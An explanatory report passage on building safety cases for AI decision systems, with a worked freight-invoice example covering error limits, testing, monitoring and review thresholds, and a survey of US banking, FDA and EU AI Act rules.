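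The retailer then sets its tolerable loss at today's 200 errors a year. It expects the model to approve 80,000 invoices and employees to handle 20,000. It allows the model 160 errors and the employees 40, so no more than 0.2% of the model's approvals may be wrong.

An average does not measure the risk of a rare, costly event, such as a carrier discovering that the model accepts duplicate invoices. The retailer therefore also caps automatic approvals at $10,000 per carrier per day and checks each carrier's account every five working days, which limits each carrier to $50,000 in automatic approvals between checks.

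The next step is to test the model on past invoices. By the rule of three, 1,500 approvals without an error would show an error rate below 0.2%, but even a good model would often fail this test. The table shows stricter and more lenient versions. In every row, a model exactly at the 0.2% limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

| Approvals tested | Most errors allowed | Chance that a model with a 0.1% error rate passes | Cost of checking at $4 each |
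|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 | 22% | $6,000 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 44% | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 79% | $40,000 |
| 20,000 | 29 | 98% | $80,000 |

The small tests are cheap but would probably reject a model twice as good as it needs to be. The largest test is worth paying for here because the model would save 80,000 reviews a year, worth $320,000. Auditors have to work out the right answers themselves, because the employees' old decisions include the mistakes the model is supposed to avoid.

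Testing a model on past invoices can't show whether it handles current ones. In silent running, the model decides on live invoices while employees do their normal work without seeing its decisions. Suppose that over eight weeks the model would approve 12,800 invoices, employees query 40 of them, and auditors find that the model was wrong to approve 6 of those 40. The auditors also check 4,000 of the approvals that employees agreed with and find 2 errors, which suggests about 6 errors among all the agreed approvals. The model's error rate is then roughly 0.1%, about twice what the auditors would have found by checking only the disagreements.

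Nothing depends on the model during silent running, so the test is safe but can't show how people will react. To find out, the retailer might try a limited release in which the model approves invoices of up to $1,000 from ten carriers for three months, and watch whether those carriers start to send different invoices. It should also check whether employees still catch mistakes when they see only the difficult cases.

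After full release, auditors recheck 1,000 randomly chosen approvals a month, at a cost of $48,000 a year. The retailer suspends the model if the auditors find five or more errors.

| True error rate | Chance of suspension in a given month |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 56% |
| 1% | 97% |

The sample would quickly reveal a serious decline, but a rise to 0.5% might go unnoticed for a month or two. The retailer should write down its other conditions for withdrawal before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the model. For example, it could stop automatic approvals if one fault costs more than $20,000, or if the supplier changes the model without notice. A named manager needs the authority to stop automatic approvals alone. Employees would then have five times as many invoices to process as before, so the safety case also has to show who would do the work.

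### When to send a case to a person

The retailer still has to decide which invoices the model should send to a reviewer. Let p be the chance that the model's decision is wrong, L the loss if that error takes effect, c the cost of a review, and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches.

Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the retailer pays c and still loses (1 − d)pL on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. Review is cheaper when c + (1 − d)pL is less than pL, which simplifies to:

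**send the case to a person when p × d × L > c**

The left side is the loss the reviewer would prevent. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the threshold for p. If a review costs $4, an error causes a $400 loss and the reviewer catches every error, the threshold is 4 ÷ 400, or 1%. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the threshold is 4 ÷ 320, or 1.25%.

| Loss from an error | Reviewer catches all | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches half |
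|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 10% | 12.5% | 20% |
| $400 | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
| $4,000 | 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.2% |

A single confidence threshold for every invoice would therefore be wasteful. The model can approve an invoice with $40 at risk when it is fairly sure, but should approve one with $4,000 at risk only if it is almost certain.

A worse reviewer raises the threshold, so fewer cases go to a person. That makes sense on cost alone, because a check that misses half the errors saves less money, but the higher threshold lets more errors through. The rule also assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct decision. If they wrongly query 2% of sound invoices and each query costs $50, each review costs about $5 in total, and the threshold for the 80% reviewer rises to about 1.6%.

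Following the rule keeps the combined cost of reviews and errors low, but it does not cap losses. If each of the 80,000 approved invoices had a 1% chance of being wrong, just under the threshold, the model would make about 800 errors a year, five times its allowance. The retailer would then have to send more cases to people than the rule recommends, or narrow the model's scope.

### When the model's confidence is wrong

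The rule works only if the estimate of p is reliable. Suppose the model assigns 99.5% confidence to each of 10,000 invoices, which implies an error rate of 0.5%. This is below the 1.25% threshold, so the retailer approves them all and expects to lose $20,000. If the true error rate is 3%, it loses $120,000. Reviewing every invoice would have cost $40,000 and left $24,000 of losses, for a total of $64,000.

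The retailer can correct for this by using the error rate it measured on past invoices with the same stated confidence. But this works only if the model states lower confidence when it is wrong. Otherwise the rule can separate invoices only by the size of the loss.

Recent evidence on whether language models abstain when they should is discouraging. In the Princeton tests, stated confidence did little to identify the failures of most customer-service agents, and CORA, the skin-disease system, still gave some wrong answers after rating its evidence sufficient. Utah's renewal service was better at choosing when to abstain, perhaps because some of its triggers were plain facts, such as a dose that didn't match the pharmacy record.

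The retailer can also use such triggers. It can send an invoice to a person if the bank account is new, the delivery record is missing or the price is well above the contract rate, regardless of the model's confidence.

Scoring may also encourage models to guess. If a test gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never lowers the score. If it deducts m marks for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds m ÷ (1 + m). To match the retailer's 1% threshold, a test would have to deduct 99 marks for each wrong approval. A buyer who compares models by ordinary accuracy could easily choose one that rarely abstains.

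A model that abstained on every invoice would make no errors, so a safety case should report the abstention rate alongside the error rate.

### What the law asks for

The legal requirements depend more on the sector than on the model.

| Rules | Language models they cover | What they ask for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| English clinical safety standards | Those in health IT systems | Hazard log and safety case | Health bodies must "have regard to" them |
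| US guidance on bank models, 2026 | None | Validation and monitoring of other models | Not enforceable |
| US examiners' framework for national banks, 2026 | Generative and agentic AI | Controls, oversight, testing | No new requirements |
| US medical device law | Those that count as devices | Depends on the risk; often review before sale | Binding |
| EU AI Act | Those in listed high-risk uses | Risk management, records, human oversight, accuracy | Binding from December 2027 |

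### US banks

SR 11-7, a 2011 letter, was the main US guidance on bank models until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as assessing whether a model's design makes sense, comparing its outputs with what actually happened, and continuing to monitor it as products, customers and markets change. This also applies to vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

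In lending, the comparison with real outcomes leaves out refused applicants, so a bank could follow the guidance carefully and still learn little about its mistaken refusals.

A footnote in the new letter excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves the choice of controls to each bank's own governance. The detailed guidance therefore covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that writes the loan memo. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

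The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. It covers what a system may do, what happens if it fails, and whether the bank can stop it and reverse its actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The framework creates no new requirements.

Controls should depend on the consequences of failure. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four tiers and AI-assisted underwriting one tier lower. The lower tier is sensible if the underwriter really decides, but if the underwriter approves whatever the model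 recommends, the two uses are equally risky.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that, under the framework, examiners may ask whether reviewers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A loan officer with 90 seconds per file would lack the practical ability, even if the job description included the authority.

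In October 2026, Khaleej Times carried a Reuters report that US regulators were asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The report relied on unnamed sources, and the regulators declined to comment.

### Clinical software in the United States

Whether a clinical tool needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends on whether it is legally a medical device. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

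- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional review the basis for its recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the recommendation.

The January 2026 version relaxed the third criterion. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that suggests one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history can qualify, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight.

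In the United States, a tool like Penda's AI Consult might meet the criteria for support to a professional because it reads typed notes, gives a reason and leaves the decision to the clinician, though its most urgent alerts could count against it. A service like Utah's would not meet them, because it makes decisions for patients.

The fourth criterion is the weakest part of the scheme because it requires only that clinicians can check the advice. A developer can meet it without measuring whether they do so successfully. The physicians in the CORA study could check every source, but they often abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support wrong advice.

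The FDA has not settled how to treat generative AI that counts as a device. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) groups them under risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale, foundation models and agents. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

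### The EU AI Act and the gap in logistics

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. It leaves out fraud detection and loans to companies. Many AI medical devices also count as high-risk, but under product-safety rules with a later deadline.

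A developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, and make it suitably accurate and robust. The developer must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the Act mentions their tendency to over-rely on its output. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must monitor its performance. For most listed uses, the developer can assess its own compliance without an outside inspector.

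These duties come closer to a safety case than anything in the US banking guidance. But the Act does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so two developers could comply with very different levels of proof.

Logistics has no general rule that a company must validate a model before letting it order stock, approve a freight invoice or suggest a customs code. Importers have a duty of reasonable care, but it does not specify any test of the software. The EU AI Act does cover some related uses, such as software that selects job applicants or monitors warehouse workers. European rules on distributing medicines also require wholesalers to validate important computer systems.

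The gap is easy to defend when a firm bears its own losses, as with surplus stock, but harder to defend when a hospital runs out of a drug because its supplier's model ordered too little. A hospital that depends on such a supplier can ask for a safety case in its contract with the supplier.

### Objections to safety cases

Safety cases can become paperwork that misses real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe. The English health standards have a related problem with enforcement. NHS England reports that focus group participants consistently found the current enforcement mechanisms insufficient.

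The best protection is a reviewer who tries to prove the claims wrong. The US banking guidance calls this "effective challenge" and recommends reviewers with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. Precise claims also help, because nobody can refute a statement as vague as "appropriate controls are in place". Auditors could refute the retailer's 0.2% limit within weeks. If a company's safety cases have never delayed or narrowed a release, they are probably a formality.

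Tests also go out of date. Changes to a generative device's models, prompts, sources and guardrails can change the device, according to the FDA discussion paper described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change and retesting the parts it affects.

If the retailer's supplier updated its model four times a year and each update required a new $80,000 test, testing would consume the entire $320,000 saving. But the retailer can reuse thousands of past invoices for which its auditors have already established the right answers. Running a new model on those costs little, and the auditors need to check only the invoices without a known answer.

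A fixed set of invoices also becomes outdated as prices change and fraudsters adopt new methods, so the retailer should replace part of it every few months. The amount of retesting can depend on how much the system has changed. A new rate table might need a few hundred cases from the carriers concerned, while a new model needs the full set and another period of silent running.

Safety cases often list human review as a safeguard although nobody has measured how well it works. The layout of hazard logs can also exaggerate its effect. Safehand, a firm that trains people to use the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* that users interpret the columns "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in many different ways. A team could count the doctor's reading of a draft note when it rates the initial risk, and again as a control. If the team assumes that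 the doctor catches nine in ten omissions, a tool that omits one allergy in 50 would appear to leave one in 500 missing after the first count and one in 5,000 after the second, although the doctor reads the note only once.

The surgery can measure how well its doctors catch errors by rechecking signed notes against recordings, or by planting harmless errors in drafts and counting how many the doctors notice. Until it has a figure, the cautious course is to assume that human review catches nothing. The figure matters only if the system isn't safe enough on that assumption. The case for deployment then depends entirely on the reviewers, and the surgery should know how good they are before relying on them.

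The hardest objection to requiring strict proof is that it can delay a system that is better than present practice. Suppose a model would prevent 20 serious injuries a year. During six more months of testing, ten people would suffer injuries that the model would have prevented. Suppose also that testing would reveal any hidden fault, and that such a fault would otherwise injure 200 people before anyone noticed. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 5%, because 5% of 200 is ten. If monitoring would stop the fault after 20 injuries, the chance would have to be above 50%.

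Good monitoring can therefore replace some of the proof needed before deployment. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards.

Launching early and relying on monitoring to catch errors suits freight invoices, because an audit can find a wrong payment within weeks and the retailer can often recover the money. It suits diagnosis and lending much less, because monitoring may not reveal a missed diagnosis or a mistaken loan refusal for years, if ever. An organisation that wants to launch early in those areas has to pay for ways to find the errors, such as following up a random sample of patients or having loan officers independently reassess some of the refused applicants.

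The comparison with present practice also has to be based on a count of current errors. The retailer could set its limit at 200 errors a year only because an audit had shown how many its employees were making. Many organisations have never done such a count, though it is often the cheapest part of a safety case and can begin before anyone has chosen a model.
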